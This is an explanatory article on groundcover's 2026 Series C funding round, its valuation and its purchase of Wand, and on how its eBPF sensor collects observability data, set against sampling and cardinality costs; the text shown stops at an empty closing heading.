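# groundcover's $100 million Series C and its bring-your-own-cloud observability platform

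## What is observability, and why has it become expensive?

On 29 July 2026 groundcover announced a $100 million Series C, a later-stage round of venture funding, led by the growth investor One Peak. The Israeli-founded company sells software for monitoring other software. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, put its value at around $500 million, about four times its value at the previous round.

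groundcover sells tools for observability, the practice of working out what running software is doing, and why it fails, from the data it emits. Engineers call that data telemetry. OpenTelemetry is an open standard and set of tools for producing it, and OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* says developers should be able to investigate a new problem without first adding more code to report on it. Developers can't know in advance which problems will occur, and much of the expense comes from trying to collect enough telemetry to investigate any of them.

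A modern online shop is usually a collection of small programs, or services, that send each other requests over a network. OpenTelemetry's *Demo Architecture* describes a practice shop with separate services for the frontend, cart, checkout, payment, currency conversion and email. Each service typically runs in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same machine. These machines, physical or virtual, are called hosts, and groundcover charges by the number of hosts. Kubernetes, an open-source system, decides which host runs which container, starts more copies when traffic rises and replaces copies that fail. A given copy of the payment service may therefore exist for only an hour. If it fails, an engineer often cannot log in to find out why, because the copy is gone and only its telemetry is left.

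### A failed checkout

Suppose a customer of such a shop, paying in Swiss francs, presses "Place order", waits ten seconds and gets an error page. The payment service has written a log line, which is a timestamped message about one event:

```
14:03:22 ERROR payment: charge cancelled, deadline exceeded (order 81734)
```

An engineer with only this line would suspect the payment service or the bank behind it. Logs usually lack context such as where a call came from, according to OpenTelemetry's primer, and that context matters a lot here.

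A metric is a number measured over time, such as the share of checkouts that fail. The shop's chart shows that share rising from 0.2% to about 0.5% at 13:40. So other customers are having the same trouble, and it began about twenty minutes before this order. The rise is too small to trigger an alert set at 1%. The chart doesn't show who the other customers are or what they have in common.

A trace is the record of one request as it passes through the parts of the system. It consists of timed steps, or spans, and for order 81734 it looks like this:

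```
frontend     POST /checkout    10.0 s    error
  checkout     PlaceOrder      10.0 s    error
    cart         GetCart        0.02 s   ok
    currency     Convert        9.6 s    ok
    payment      Charge         0.3 s    cancelled
```

The delay came from currency conversion, not the payment service. Conversion used 9.6 of the ten seconds that the frontend allows, so payment had barely begun when time ran out. If the services also write the trace's identifier into their logs, the engineer can look up what the currency service logged during those 9.6 seconds and find the cause, "no cached rate for CHF, retrying". The engineer needed all three kinds of telemetry to find it easily.

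A single click can also generate a lot of data. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one large system at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, produced between 18.6 and 20.5 pebibytes of traces a day. A pebibyte is a little over a million gigabytes. The five services with the most trace data averaged 7,639 gigabytes a day. Storing that amount every day would cost about $114,590 a month, at the paper's price of 50 cents per gibibyte per month.

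### Sampling, early or late

Few companies keep everything. They sample, which means that they keep only a fraction of the telemetry, most often of the traces.

In head sampling, the tracing software decides whether to trace a request when it enters the system. It marks, say, one request in a hundred at random, and every service records spans only for marked requests. This keeps overhead low, because the services never produce trace data for the other ninety-nine. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) gives 5% as an example of a fixed rate. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports a default of 0.1% in Jaeger, a popular open-source tracing tool, and rates as low as 0.001% in some production systems.

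The weakness is that nobody can know at the start of a request how it will end. Suppose the Swiss-franc fault hits 50 checkouts and the shop samples 1% of requests at random. Each failed checkout has a 99% chance of not being traced, so there is about a 60% chance (0.99^50) that the engineer has a chart of the failures but no trace of any of them. At Jaeger's default sampling rate, that chance rises to 95%. At a 1% rate, the fault would need to hit about 300 requests to give the engineer a 95% chance of at least one useful trace.

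This matters little if you only want to know how long a typical checkout takes. With 20,000 checkouts a day, a 1% sample still leaves about 200 traces, enough for a decent estimate. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* states that in high-volume systems, a sample of 1% or less commonly represents the rest "very accurately". But that accuracy doesn't help with a rare case, which the sample may not include.

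Tail sampling waits until a request has finished before deciding whether to keep its trace. The shop can then keep every trace that contains an error or took longer than five seconds, including those of all 50 failures. But this saves little besides storage, because every service must produce spans for every request and send them to a collector, which holds them until the trace is complete and then discards most of them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this takes 100 times the collecting capacity of 1% head sampling, even if the collectors scale perfectly. In their tests, tail sampling with OpenTelemetry could also halve the number of requests the application handled.

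It can also miss problems, since somebody has to write the rule for what counts as interesting. *Gleaner* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows a trace with a normal duration and a success status in which one service had logged a serious failure to read its configuration. A rule that looks for failed or slow requests would discard that trace. *UniSage* (2025) describes how information is also lost when a company thins its logs and traces under separate rules. The shop might keep the trace of order 81734 but discard the log line about the missing exchange rate, so the engineer would know where the fault was but not what caused it.

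The best figure for how often engineers miss what sampling removed also comes from Alibaba. Huang and colleagues found that over about a month in early 2024, 27.17% of analysts' trace queries came back empty because sampling had discarded the trace, even with head and tail sampling combined. In one case analysts needed particular requests from four days earlier, which no rule could have picked out at the time. That is a large share of queries, though Alibaba is hardly a typical company, and an empty query doesn't always mean a failed diagnosis, because a similar trace may do just as well.

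Some designs fall in between. Hindsight, a system from Zhang and colleagues, holds trace data briefly in each machine's memory and collects it only when a symptom appears. Mint, from Huang and colleagues, stores each pattern shared by many requests only once. It also keeps a basic record of every request, but full details only for the sampled ones. In their experiments, this cut trace storage to an average of 2.7% of its former size.

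### Cardinality

Metrics become expensive because of labels, the tags that let an engineer break a metric down by service or by machine. Metrics otherwise look cheap compared with other telemetry, because "checkouts per minute" is one number per minute however many customers the shop has.

Cardinality is the number of distinct combinations of labels on a metric. Mierzwa, in *How Cloudflare runs Prometheus at scale*, explains it with a count of drinks. If the labels are coffee or tea and hot or cold, there are up to four combinations, and a further label with two values makes eight. Now count the requests in a large shop with 100 services, where each service has 50 endpoints (the addresses of its particular operations), each endpoint can return 10 status codes, and the whole runs on 200 hosts:

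100 × 50 × 10 × 200 = 10,000,000

Every combination that occurs becomes a separate time series, which the database must store and index. According to Prometheus's guidelines, this causes most of the performance problems in Prometheus, the de facto standard among open-source metrics systems.

Ten million is the maximum, and real systems are usually well below it. If each service runs on only four of the 200 hosts, the maximum falls to 200,000. Schwartz points out in *When Can You Add Prometheus Labels Without Increasing Cardinality?* that some labels don't increase the count at all. For example, adding a data centre label to a metric that already has a host label doesn't change the count, because each host is in only one data centre.

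Labels are dangerous when there is no limit on their values. Grafana Labs, which sells a hosted metrics service, tells users in *Use bounded labels* never to put customer IDs, request IDs or IP addresses in a label, because every new value is another series "that's billed and indexed". The advice is sensible, but engineers often want to know which customers are affected, and it leaves them to find out from logs and traces, which companies sample. A currency label would have exposed the Swiss-franc fault at once, but with 30 currencies it would also have raised the maximum number of series for that metric by as much as thirtyfold.

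Mierzwa explains how the costs arise inside the database. Prometheus keeps each active series in memory, so adding a two-valued label to every metric might double the memory it needs, and a sudden flood of new values can crash the server and stop the monitoring. Even a series that Prometheus reads only once stays in memory for one to three hours. This is a problem for Kubernetes because, if the container's name is a label, every replacement container starts a new set of series. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, had 916 Prometheus servers and about 4.9 billion series when Mierzwa wrote.

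Reading the data costs money as well. In *TurboProm*, Srivastava, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sent ten queries a second to Prometheus on a 16-core machine while it took in 640,000 measurements a second, and the slowest 5% of answers took 40 seconds or longer. They estimated that handling 2,500 queries a second, the load the ride-hailing company Uber reports, with a five-second limit on response time would require 2,000 machines and cost about $448,000 a month. That figure is extrapolated from one machine in a paper that proposes a cheaper system, so it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

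### Paying by volume

Half of the respondents to a 2026 survey by Grafana Labs use software as a service for at least some of their observability, IT Brief New Zealand reported. The vendor runs such software on its own computers, and customers pay a subscription to use it over the internet. Many vendors charge by the volume of telemetry they take in.

Customers then have to decide whether to pay for each log line before they know if it will be useful, since the outage it would explain may never happen. So engineers lower the sampling rate, strip labels, or leave whole systems unmonitored. SiliconANGLE's *Cloud observability startup Groundcover raises $100M in funding* (2026) gives the example of a startup that decides not to monitor its development environment. In Elastic's *The Landscape of Observability in 2026 Report*, a survey of more than 500 IT decision-makers, 67% had met unexpected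 costs or overages. To control costs, 42% deploy observability only in critical environments and 33% have cut the number of data collectors. In *Why Does Observability Feel so Expensive?* (2026), Honeycomb's Charity Majors estimates that most companies spend 20 to 25% of their infrastructure budget on observability. Both Elastic and Honeycomb sell observability software.

AI may add to the volume of telemetry. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a database query, and each call can produce its own spans and logs. In its funding announcement, groundcover said that the telemetry needed to monitor modern systems is "doubling every few months", but gave no source. SiliconANGLE's *Cloud-native observability enters a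 new phase* (2026) cites sources including Chronosphere, another vendor, for the figure that log data is growing by more than 250% a year, which means it doubles roughly every six or seven months. Both figures come from companies that benefit if customers believe them.

groundcover's answer is to charge by the host. According to groundcover's *Introduction* to its product, customers can therefore afford to watch the development and test systems they used to leave dark. The incentive to discard data gets weaker under such a price, but it does not disappear, because the customer still pays for the computers and disks that hold the data. Some of the cost is physical, and no price list removes it. When *Service-Level Energy Modeling and Experimentation for Cloud-Native Microservices* (2025) raised trace sampling in a test system from 1% to 50%, the number of traces grew 49-fold and total energy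 use rose by up to 47%, almost all of it in storing and moving telemetry.

Companies could probably discard much of their telemetry. Many organizations estimate that about 70% of their observability spending goes on logs that nobody queries, according to the same SiliconANGLE article on Chronosphere, though Chronosphere sells tools for cutting logs. Grafana Labs checked metrics in more than 150 customer environments against dashboards, alerts and 30 days of queries, and found that customers could cut their time series by 20 to 50% on average by merging those that people did not use. Grafana Labs also has a product to sell, but its figure is more reliable because it measured actual use.

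Unread data can still be worth having. Nearly all security-camera footage goes unwatched, but shops keep it for a few weeks in case they need it. Datadog's *Ingestion Sampling with OpenTelemetry*, the documentation of one of groundcover's largest rivals, tells customers that taking in every trace is "often unnecessary". Chronosphere's chief executive, Martin Mao, told SiliconANGLE that existing vendors are "motivated to get people to produce as much data as possible". These statements are compatible because volume pricing brings vendors more revenue when customers send more data, which gives customers a reason to send less. Pricing per host removes much of that incentive, even where it usefully keeps out junk data.

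Collecting data of little use causes problems beyond the storage bill. In a Grafana Labs (2026) survey with more than 1,300 responses, 38% named complexity and overhead as their biggest concern. Next came the difficulty of telling signal from noise, at 34%, and cost, at 31%, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Yang and colleagues have experimental evidence that noise can do harm. They injected 161 faults into a test system, collected over 1.4 million traces, and found that automatic fault-finding tools were more accurate on a well-chosen 1% of the traces than on the complete set. However, Gleaner, which chose that 1%, had to examine every trace first, so the result supports storing fewer traces but is weak evidence for collecting fewer.

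## What did groundcover raise, from whom, and at what price?

groundcover has raised $160 million since 2021, and $100 million of that came in the Series C of July 2026. Shahar Azulay, now chief executive, and Yechezkel Rabinovich, now chief technology officer, founded the company. The two had served together in the cyber unit of the Israeli Prime Minister's Office, where they developed and managed cyber and infrastructure systems, according to CTech's *We want to replace Datadog*. CTech is Calcalist's English-language edition.

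groundcover's first announced funding totaled $24.5 million. According to APMdigest's *groundcover Raises $24.5M in Funding*, it consisted of $4.5 million in seed money, the earliest stage of venture funding, and a $20 million Series A. Zeev Ventures, investor Oren Zeev's one-person firm, led the Series A, joined by existing investors Angular Ventures, Heavybit and Jibe. groundcover (2025) announced a $35 million Series B on 10 April of that year from the same four firms, again led by Zeev Ventures, which brought the total to about $60 million.

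On 29 July, groundcover (2026) announced the $100 million Series C, led by One Peak, which manages more than $4 billion and invests in fast-growing technology companies past the start-up stage. Morgan Stanley Expansion Capital, a part of the bank's investment arm that backs late-stage private companies, also invested, as did all four earlier investors. groundcover did not say how much each investor contributed. Proskauer (2026), the law firm that advised One Peak, confirmed the total and the list of investors in August.

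A major part of the money will go into sales and marketing, mostly to win customers in North America. groundcover also plans to enter new countries, sell more through the large cloud providers and extend the product, including its AI features. Azulay told Calcalist that the company would hire more engineers and "may acquire talented teams". None of these plans has a published budget. Spending heavily on sales is normal at this stage, but *The grid software runs on* (Azulay, 2026), posted the same day, has a different emphasis and presents the $100 million as money to build a new layer for software to run on.

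In the announcement, One Peak co-founder David Klein says that AI needs a completely different architecture for observability and that "groundcover is the only company that has built it". Azulay's post presents the same sentence, word for word, as groundcover's own statement, so it is safer to treat Klein's remark as shared marketing copy than as an investor's independent finding. The price One Peak paid is better evidence of its opinion.

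### How the valuation is known

groundcover has not published that price. There is no valuation in its announcement or in Azulay's post, and Proskauer gave none either. The figure of around $500 million comes from CTech, which named no source for it. Globes' *Full stack observability co groundcover raises $100m* (2026) has the same figure and attributes it to estimates by "market sources". SiliconANGLE also printed it, but credited CTech. So there are at most two independent reports, and both newspapers may have spoken to the same person. The number is still plausible. Azulay gave Calcalist an interview for the article that contains it, and it implies that investors bought a fairly ordinary share of the company.

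How large a share depends on something neither newspaper reported, which is whether the $500 million includes the new money:

```
$500 million includes the new money:   100 / 500         = 20%
$500 million excludes the new money:   100 / (500 + 100) = 16.7%
```

This is the stake that all the investors in the round bought between them, on top of whatever the four earlier firms already held.

The fourfold rise since the previous round would put the Series B valuation at about $125 million. The founders' shares may have risen less than fourfold. If both valuations include the money raised in their own rounds, $100 million of the $500 million is new cash, and the older shares are worth $400 million, or 3.2 times their value after the Series B.

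A valuation like this is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. The newest shares often carry protections that founders' and employees' shares lack, such as a right to be repaid first if the company is sold for a low price, so the valuation tends to be higher than what the whole company would sell for. However, the Series C price is probably a better guide than the Series B price was, because One Peak did not already own shares. Zeev Ventures, which led the Series B, did, and an existing investor has mixed interests because a high price buys it fewer new shares but makes its old ones look more valuable.

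### Revenue, customers and staff

groundcover said that its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had tripled in a year. It did not say from what to what. CTech reported that the company generates "tens of millions of dollars" in annual revenue, which could mean anything from $20 million to $90 million. CTech and Globes both put the staff at 140, and groundcover counts more than 250 paying customers. With those numbers and a $500 million valuation, the range works out as follows:

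| Annual revenue | Valuation as a multiple of revenue | Average revenue per customer | Revenue per employee | Time to reach $100 million, if revenue triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25 | $80,000 | $143,000 | 18 months |
| $50 million | 10 | $200,000 | $357,000 | 8 months |
| $90 million | 5.6 | $360,000 | $643,000 | 5 weeks |

Investors could have paid anywhere from 5.6 to 25 times revenue, but the lower half of the revenue range looks more likely, which puts the multiple somewhere between 10 and 25. CTech reported that groundcover aims for approximately $100 million in annual sales "over the coming years". If revenue were already $90 million and tripling every year, the company would get there in about five weeks and would be unlikely to describe it as a goal for the coming years. Revenue of $90 million would also mean $643,000 per employee, which would be remarkable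 for a young company that had just doubled its staff. If the $500 million valuation includes the new cash, investors valued the existing business at only $400 million, and the multiple falls to between 8 and 20.

Even a multiple of 25 is less extravagant if the growth continues, because revenue of $20 million would become $60 million in a year, and $500 million is about eight times that. Azulay also told Calcalist that groundcover does not pay for the cloud infrastructure that holds its customers' data, because the data sits in the customers' own accounts. Groundcover may therefore make more profit on each dollar of revenue than a vendor that stores the data itself, but it has not published its margins, so outsiders cannot check how much more.

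ARR growth has slowed. In April 2025 groundcover reported that ARR had grown by over 500% from the year before, or more than sixfold, presumably from a small base. Tripling in a year is still fast, and at that rate ARR would have risen a little over fourfold in the fifteen and a half months between the Series B and the Series C, about as much as the valuation. By this rough estimate, One Peak paid about the same for each dollar of ARR as Zeev Ventures had, so ARR growth could explain the higher valuation without a surge of enthusiasm for AI.

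Azulay's post and Globes report a tripling of revenue, not of ARR, and the two measures can differ. If a company's ARR climbs steadily from $10 million to $30 million over a year, it earns only about $20 million during that year, because most customers were not yet paying at the start. CTech's "tens of millions" could refer to either measure. If it means ARR, revenue over the past twelve months was a good deal lower, and the multiple on that revenue was higher than in the table.

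The customer count is also ambiguous. In April 2025 groundcover said that "hundreds of enterprises" used its platform. If at least 200 of them were paying customers, the number grew by a quarter or less to reach 250, and most of the growth in ARR came from customers paying more, with the average bill more than doubling. But many of those enterprises may have paid nothing, since groundcover had offered a free tier from the beginning. In that case, the company has been good at winning new customers or converting free users, and there is less evidence about how much existing customers increase their spending.

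Customers' bills also vary widely around the average. groundcover said it had closed "multiple seven-figure deals" in the past year, without saying whether the sums were annual. A three-year contract for $1.2 million would qualify, but it brings in only $400,000 a year. StorageNewsletter's *Groundcover Raises $100 Million Series C to Create the Observability Platform* (2026), an edited version of the press release, has "7 figure ACV deals", where ACV is annual contract value, which would mean at least $1 million a year from each. Globes described even larger deals, several of them worth millions of dollars each. If four customers each pay $1 million a year and total revenue is $20 million, those four supply a fifth of it, and the rest pay an average of about $65,000. Losing one of the four would then reduce revenue by about as much as losing fifteen of the others.

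Accounts also differ on groundcover's largest customers. The announcement and Azulay's post both describe customers ranging up to the "Fortune 5", the five largest American companies by revenue. CTech wrote "Fortune 500", which is consistent with that but a much weaker claim. In April 2025 groundcover claimed customers in the Fortune 100. It has not named any Fortune 5 customer or said whether the product is used across the company or in one team.

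Of the 140 employees, 80 work in Israel and the rest in Boston and San Francisco. groundcover had 60 employees in April 2025. It does not disclose its costs, but staff numbers allow a very rough estimate. Assuming each employee costs $200,000 a year, including office space and taxes, 140 employees cost $28 million a year. Even without advertising or travel, that is more than the company's revenue at the bottom of the range. groundcover may well be losing money, as most companies at this stage do, but there is no public figure for its losses or for how long the $100 million should last.

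The most useful missing number is retention. groundcover reported "strong net revenue expansion" from existing customers, which means that increases in what they paid outweighed cancellations and reductions. Net retention usually compares what last year's customers pay now with what they paid then. If they paid $10 million then and pay $13 million now, it is 130%. That would be excellent, but one customer in five could still have left if the others had expanded enough. To judge whether customers stay, an investor would want both the net figure and the share of revenue lost to cancellations, which One Peak presumably saw.

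### The reseller figures

Part of the money is meant to pay for sales through partners, which are resellers, consultancies and cloud providers that bring groundcover customers. groundcover (2026) reported on 26 August that its partner pipeline, the sales it hopes to make through partners but has not yet made, had grown eightfold over the past year, to more than 10% of its total pipeline.

AWS and Google Cloud account for half of the partner pipeline, up from zero a year earlier, and for more than half of its eightfold growth. If partners brought in $1 million of potential sales a year ago and bring in $8 million now, $4 million of that comes from the two cloud providers and $4 million from ordinary resellers. The resellers' pipeline therefore grew fourfold, not much faster than groundcover's own ARR. The cloud partnerships took a while to produce results, since groundcover said in April 2025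 that it was investing heavily in both.

The starting point of the comparison is unclear as well. Hui (2026), in *groundcover's Partner Ecosystem Is Scaling Fast*, a post on the company's site, dates the eightfold growth from the launch of the partner programme, "a little under a year" before. A new programme starts with almost nothing in its pipeline, so eightfold growth is not hard to achieve. When groundcover launched the programme in October 2025, with early partners that included IBM's Octo division, it planned to judge success by pipeline, customer wins and customer references, but the August figures cover only pipeline.

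John Broad, who runs the programme, told Channel Insider (*groundcover Adds Natural-Language Observability Dashboards*, 2026) that groundcover doesn't expect partners to sell on its behalf. It wants them to explain what a customer cares about, and its own staff then help make the case. That should make sales calls better informed, but groundcover must keep hiring salespeople as the pipeline grows. Broad added that more than half of groundcover's customers are moving wholly or partly away from Datadog, often after trying to control their Datadog costs. groundcover plans to start paying for partners' own marketing campaigns in early 2027.

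### The purchase of Wand

On 24 September 2026, groundcover announced its first acquisition, the Israeli startup Wand, whose founders and employees are joining the company. *Groundcover picks up Kubernetes optimization startup Wand in its first acquisition* (Riley, 2026) and *Groundcover buys Wand to add automated Kubernetes resource management* (Pituchim, 2026) both report that groundcover did not disclose the price. CTech put it at "tens of millions of dollars" in a headline the same day. If that is right and groundcover paid in cash, the deal used up at least a fifth of the Series C within two months. Groundcover may instead have paid partly in shares, which would have used less cash but diluted the investors who had just bought in.

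Wand's software adjusts how much processor time and memory programs get under Kubernetes. Engineers using Kubernetes request these amounts for each container in advance, usually before they have seen it run under real load. Requesting too much wastes the excess on every copy, while requesting too little may cause the program to slow down or fail when traffic rises. Even a good estimate goes out of date as the software changes.

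Kubernetes users already have tools called autoscalers for this. One changes the size of each copy's request, another changes the number of copies, and a third adds or removes machines. According to groundcover, they typically run independently and can work against each other, as Riley explains. Suppose a shop runs ten copies of its payment service. Each requests one processor core and uses half of it, and the shop has set Kubernetes to aim for 50% use. The first autoscaler cuts each request to 0.625 of a core because half the core is unused. Traffic hasn't changed, so each copy still uses half a core, but this is now 80% of its request. Because that is above the 50% target, the second autoscaler raises the number of copies from ten to sixteen. Sixteen copies at 0.625 of a core reserve ten cores, the same as before, so the shop saves nothing.

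Wand makes all three decisions together and applies them to running systems rather than just recommending them to engineers. The company says it puts performance and availability first and takes savings from the capacity left over. There is little independent evidence of how well this works. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, or CNCF (2026), which oversees Kubernetes, listed Wand among 21 new silver members in March, but membership is not a test of the product. On AWS Marketplace's *Wand* page, the software had no customer reviews and cost $1.50 a month for each running pod, the small group of containers that Kubernetes manages as a unit. A company with 1,000 pods would pay $1,500 a month, so Wand would have to cut its computing costs by more than that to be worth buying for savings alone.

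groundcover intends to offer Wand's technology to its customers, and also to use it on its own software. The second use addresses a weakness in groundcover's pricing. Customers pay for the computers that its platform runs on, so a more efficient platform would lower their cloud bills and make it cheaper to keep all their telemetry. groundcover gave no timeline for either plan.

Its argument for combining the two companies is that Wand will make better decisions with more history. A service may look too large based on the past hour but be the right size for the traffic that arrives every Monday morning, and a tool that shrank it on Sunday night could cause an outage. But Wand needs only a few weeks of processor and memory metrics to learn the Monday pattern, not every trace and log line, and most monitoring systems can store those metrics cheaply. The history would be more valuable if Wand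 could also learn which requests cause the load, or whether customers got errors after it last cut a service's resources.

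## How does groundcover collect data without changes to the code?

Developers usually get traces by instrumenting each service, which means adding code that reports what the service does. With one of OpenTelemetry's software development kits (SDKs), a developer imports a library, wraps the functions that handle requests and releases a new version of the service. The library times each request and adds a trace identifier to any calls the service makes, so the next service can continue the trace. The shop with the failed checkout would have to do this for five services, possibly in five languages.

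*Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing* (Krasnovsky, 2026) cites a survey in which six of ten customers of the tracing tool DeepFlow needed hours or days to instrument a single component. It also cites a 2025 Grafana Labs survey in which 95% of respondents used metrics but only 57% used traces. The effort of instrumentation may partly explain this gap.

groundcover's sensor instead records traffic from the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. This isn't the only way to avoid editing code. SiliconANGLE describes OpenTelemetry as requiring code modifications, but for many languages it can add its library automatically. For programs written in Go, it can do so while compiling them. OpenTelemetry recommends that method for teams that can rebuild their application, and observation from the kernel for those that can't or that want to cover several languages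 from outside. The particular attraction of the kernel is that one installation covers the programs on a machine, including those that nobody remembered to instrument, and most don't need a restart.

### How eBPF works

A program cannot use the network directly. It has to ask the kernel to send or receive data, through a system call, whatever language its developers used. eBPF is a Linux facility that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, where they can record those calls. It works in four steps:

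1. A sensor process with administrative privileges loads a small program into the kernel.
2. The verifier, which is part of the kernel, checks the program and rejects it if it could access memory unsafely or run forever. The kernel then translates an accepted program into machine code.
3. The sensor attaches the program to a function. A kprobe attaches to a function in the kernel, such as the one that sends network data. A uprobe attaches to a function in an application or library. The kernel places a breakpoint there, and whenever a process reaches it, the processor switches to the kernel, runs the eBPF program and then resumes the application.
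4. The eBPF program writes the details of each event to shared memory. An ordinary process outside the kernel, in what engineers call user space, reads them and does the slower work of turning them into traces and metrics.

The verifier makes it acceptable to run eBPF programs in the kernel on production machines, because a bug in ordinary kernel code can crash the whole system. But the verifier can also reject useful programs. *Pull-based Scraping vs. eBPF Auto-instrumentation* (Ilchev, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested Beyla, an open-source eBPF tool from Grafana Labs. Ilchev needed a recent version because earlier ones hit the verifier's instruction limit on the test system.

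### One encrypted request

Suppose the checkout service asks the currency service for a price in Swiss francs. The two run on different hosts, and TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, encrypts the connection. The calls look roughly like this:

```
checkout   SSL_write   POST /convert ... "to": "CHF"    14:03:12.1
checkout   write       (encrypted bytes)
currency   read        (encrypted bytes)
currency   SSL_read    POST /convert ... "to": "CHF"    14:03:12.1

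           ... 9.6 seconds ...

currency   SSL_write   HTTP/1.1 200 OK ...              14:03:21.7
currency   write       (encrypted bytes)
checkout   read        (encrypted bytes)
checkout   SSL_read    HTTP/1.1 200 OK ...              14:03:21.7
```

A sensor that records only the system calls `write` and `read` can show which process exchanged data with which address, when, and how many bytes, but the encrypted content is unreadable. `SSL_write` and `SSL_read` belong to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The checkout service passes its readable request to `SSL_write` for encryption, so a uprobe on that function can copy the text without needing a key. `SSL_read` is slightly harder to probe because its buffer holds the decrypted text only when the function returns. Pixie, another open-source tool, therefore uses four probes for each library, at the entry and return of both functions,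 according to groundcover's *eBPF auto instrumentation explained*.

The sensor must then interpret the bytes. *Making encrypted Java traffic observable with eBPF* (Sivko, 2026) explains that Coroot, another open-source tool, identifies the protocol from the first bytes of each message. A message that starts with `POST /convert`, for example, is an HTTP request, while database protocols have their own formats. Requests and responses are easy to pair on an ordinary HTTP/1.1 connection because responses come back in the order of the requests. HTTP/2 mixes many exchanges on one connection but numbers each one. The latency is the difference between the request and response timestamps, which is 9.6 seconds in this example. It is measured at the network layer, so it includes any time the request waited before the service's own code started handling it, and an SDK inside the service would miss that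 wait.

At this point the sensor has process numbers and network addresses but no service names. The kernel tracks which container a process belongs to, and Kubernetes can supply the names of the pod and service. According to groundcover's *Overview*, a component called k8s-watcher gathers this information.

Networks often rewrite addresses in transit, which can make them misleading. In *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple*, Landau, Blanken and colleagues (2025) explain that Coroot looks up the original address in the host's translation table, but this fails if equipment outside the customer's control rewrote it. Their system, Ripple, marks a packet on each connection with an identifier. It found service dependencies with 100% precision and recall in most of nine test scenarios.

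### groundcover's sensor

One copy of Flora, groundcover's sensor, runs on each node, the Kubernetes term for a host. groundcover's product introduction describes it as running on "a dedicated node" in each cluster. That must be a mistake, because Flora uses eBPF, and an eBPF program can observe only processes that share its kernel.

groundcover's *Supported Technologies* lists twelve protocols, including HTTP, gRPC (a common way for services to call each other), Kafka and several databases. It covers encrypted traffic from OpenSSL, Go, Node.js and Java. Each trace contains both services, the resource requested and the full headers and bodies of the request and response, according to groundcover's *Traces*. This would help with the Swiss-franc fault. An engineer could search request bodies for "CHF" even though nobody had thought to add a currency label.

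### What the kernel misses

Much of what an engineer wants to know never passes through a system call. The request body contains "CHF", but the sensor cannot record that the customer is on a trial plan or is trying to pay for the third time unless a service also sends that information somewhere. The sensor also has little information about work inside a process. If the currency service had spent 9.6 seconds in a badly written loop, the sensor would record a slow response but not the loop.

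The hardest part is connecting an incoming request with the outgoing calls it causes. If the checkout service is handling 50 orders at once and makes three calls for each, the kernel handles 50 incoming requests and 150 outgoing calls, with nothing to show which calls belong to which request. Many eBPF tools match them by thread, a sequence of work that the kernel schedules on a processor. If thread 7 receives an order and then calls the currency service, the call probably belongs to that order. But this matching fails when a program moves work from one thread to another, as many do.

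Matching requests by operating-system thread can fail badly with Java's virtual threads, which are lightweight threads that Java moves between operating-system threads as they run. OpenTelemetry's own eBPF tool, *OpenTelemetry eBPF Instrumentation* (OBI), originally matched requests this way. With virtual threads turned on, 91.5% of requests had moved to a different operating-system thread by the time they made their outgoing call. As a result, OBI could not connect 63.3% of the downstream spans to the requests that caused them, according to *Towards Runtime-Aware Observability for Java Virtual Threads* (2026). OBI's developers fixed this by reporting every thread switch to the eBPF program. Each report takes an additional system call, and they gave no figures for the overhead.

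Simpler questions can be answered without this link. Krasnovsky tested OBI, Coroot and DeepFlow on three public applications, with SDK tracing absent, partial or complete, to build models that predict whether an operation, such as a checkout, would survive the failure of particular components. With SDK tracing off, OBI provided enough data to model all seven operations in two of the three applications. Over three repetitions, the predictions exactly matched later tests in 17 of 21 cases. This is good evidence that eBPF can map which services depend on which. However, this test was easier than reconstructing the trace of order 81734, because each dependency only had to appear somewhere in the data, not in the record of a particular request.

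An OpenTelemetry SDK can supply what is missing because it runs inside the service. It keeps the trace identifier with the work when it moves between threads, times internal steps and attaches details such as the customer's plan. groundcover accepts traces from OpenTelemetry and Datadog's software, and describes distributed tracing, which joins all the steps of one request, as an advantage of doing so. A customer that relies on Flora alone will therefore probably get separate records of the cart, currency and payment calls, rather than the single tree that made the failed checkout easy to diagnose.

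groundcover's guide to eBPF recommends using both, with "breadth by default, depth by exception". It expects that only a minority of services in most companies will need an SDK. That seems reasonable, but the services that need one may well be those at the centre of the business, like checkout. A trace also has gaps wherever a service fails to pass on the identifier, so instrumenting one service is often not enough.

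### Kernels, privileges and Java

Flora needs Linux kernel 5.3 or later, with built-in type information that lets the same eBPF program adapt to different kernels. Most current distributions meet these requirements. On hosts that don't, groundcover can still collect logs and basic processor and memory metrics, but not eBPF traces or the metrics it derives from them, according to groundcover's *Kernel requirements for eBPF sensor*. Flora can't monitor Windows hosts or managed platforms that give customers no access to the kernel.

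The sensor also needs a privileged container, which has far more power over the host than a normal one. The same page tells customers there is "nothing to worry about" because eBPF is safe by design, but the verifier restricts only the eBPF program, not the container that loads it. groundcover's own guide calls the arrangement "a real attack surface". An attacker who controls a container with these privileges can escape to the host and read other programs' secrets. The guide recommends isolating the sensor in its own namespace, a separate section of the Kubernetes cluster, and limiting who can create containers there. According to OpenTelemetry's *OBI security, permissions, and capabilities*, OBI is designed to use only the kernel permissions that its current settings require, although some features still need very broad ones.

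Encrypted traffic is harder to read from programs written in some languages. A uprobe must be attached to a specific function, so groundcover cannot read encrypted traffic from programs whose developers have stripped out the symbols that identify functions. Java programs often use encryption code written in Java, which has no `SSL_write` for a uprobe to attach to.

For encrypted Java traffic, groundcover injects a Java agent, which is code that runs inside the application. groundcover's *Enabling SSL Tracing in Java Applications* says the agent has "more potential to interfere" with the application than eBPF does, and recommends trying it outside production first. The feature is off by default. Developers still don't have to edit their code, but monitoring no longer stays outside the application's process. This exception is significant because Java is common in large companies.

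### What does it cost to run?

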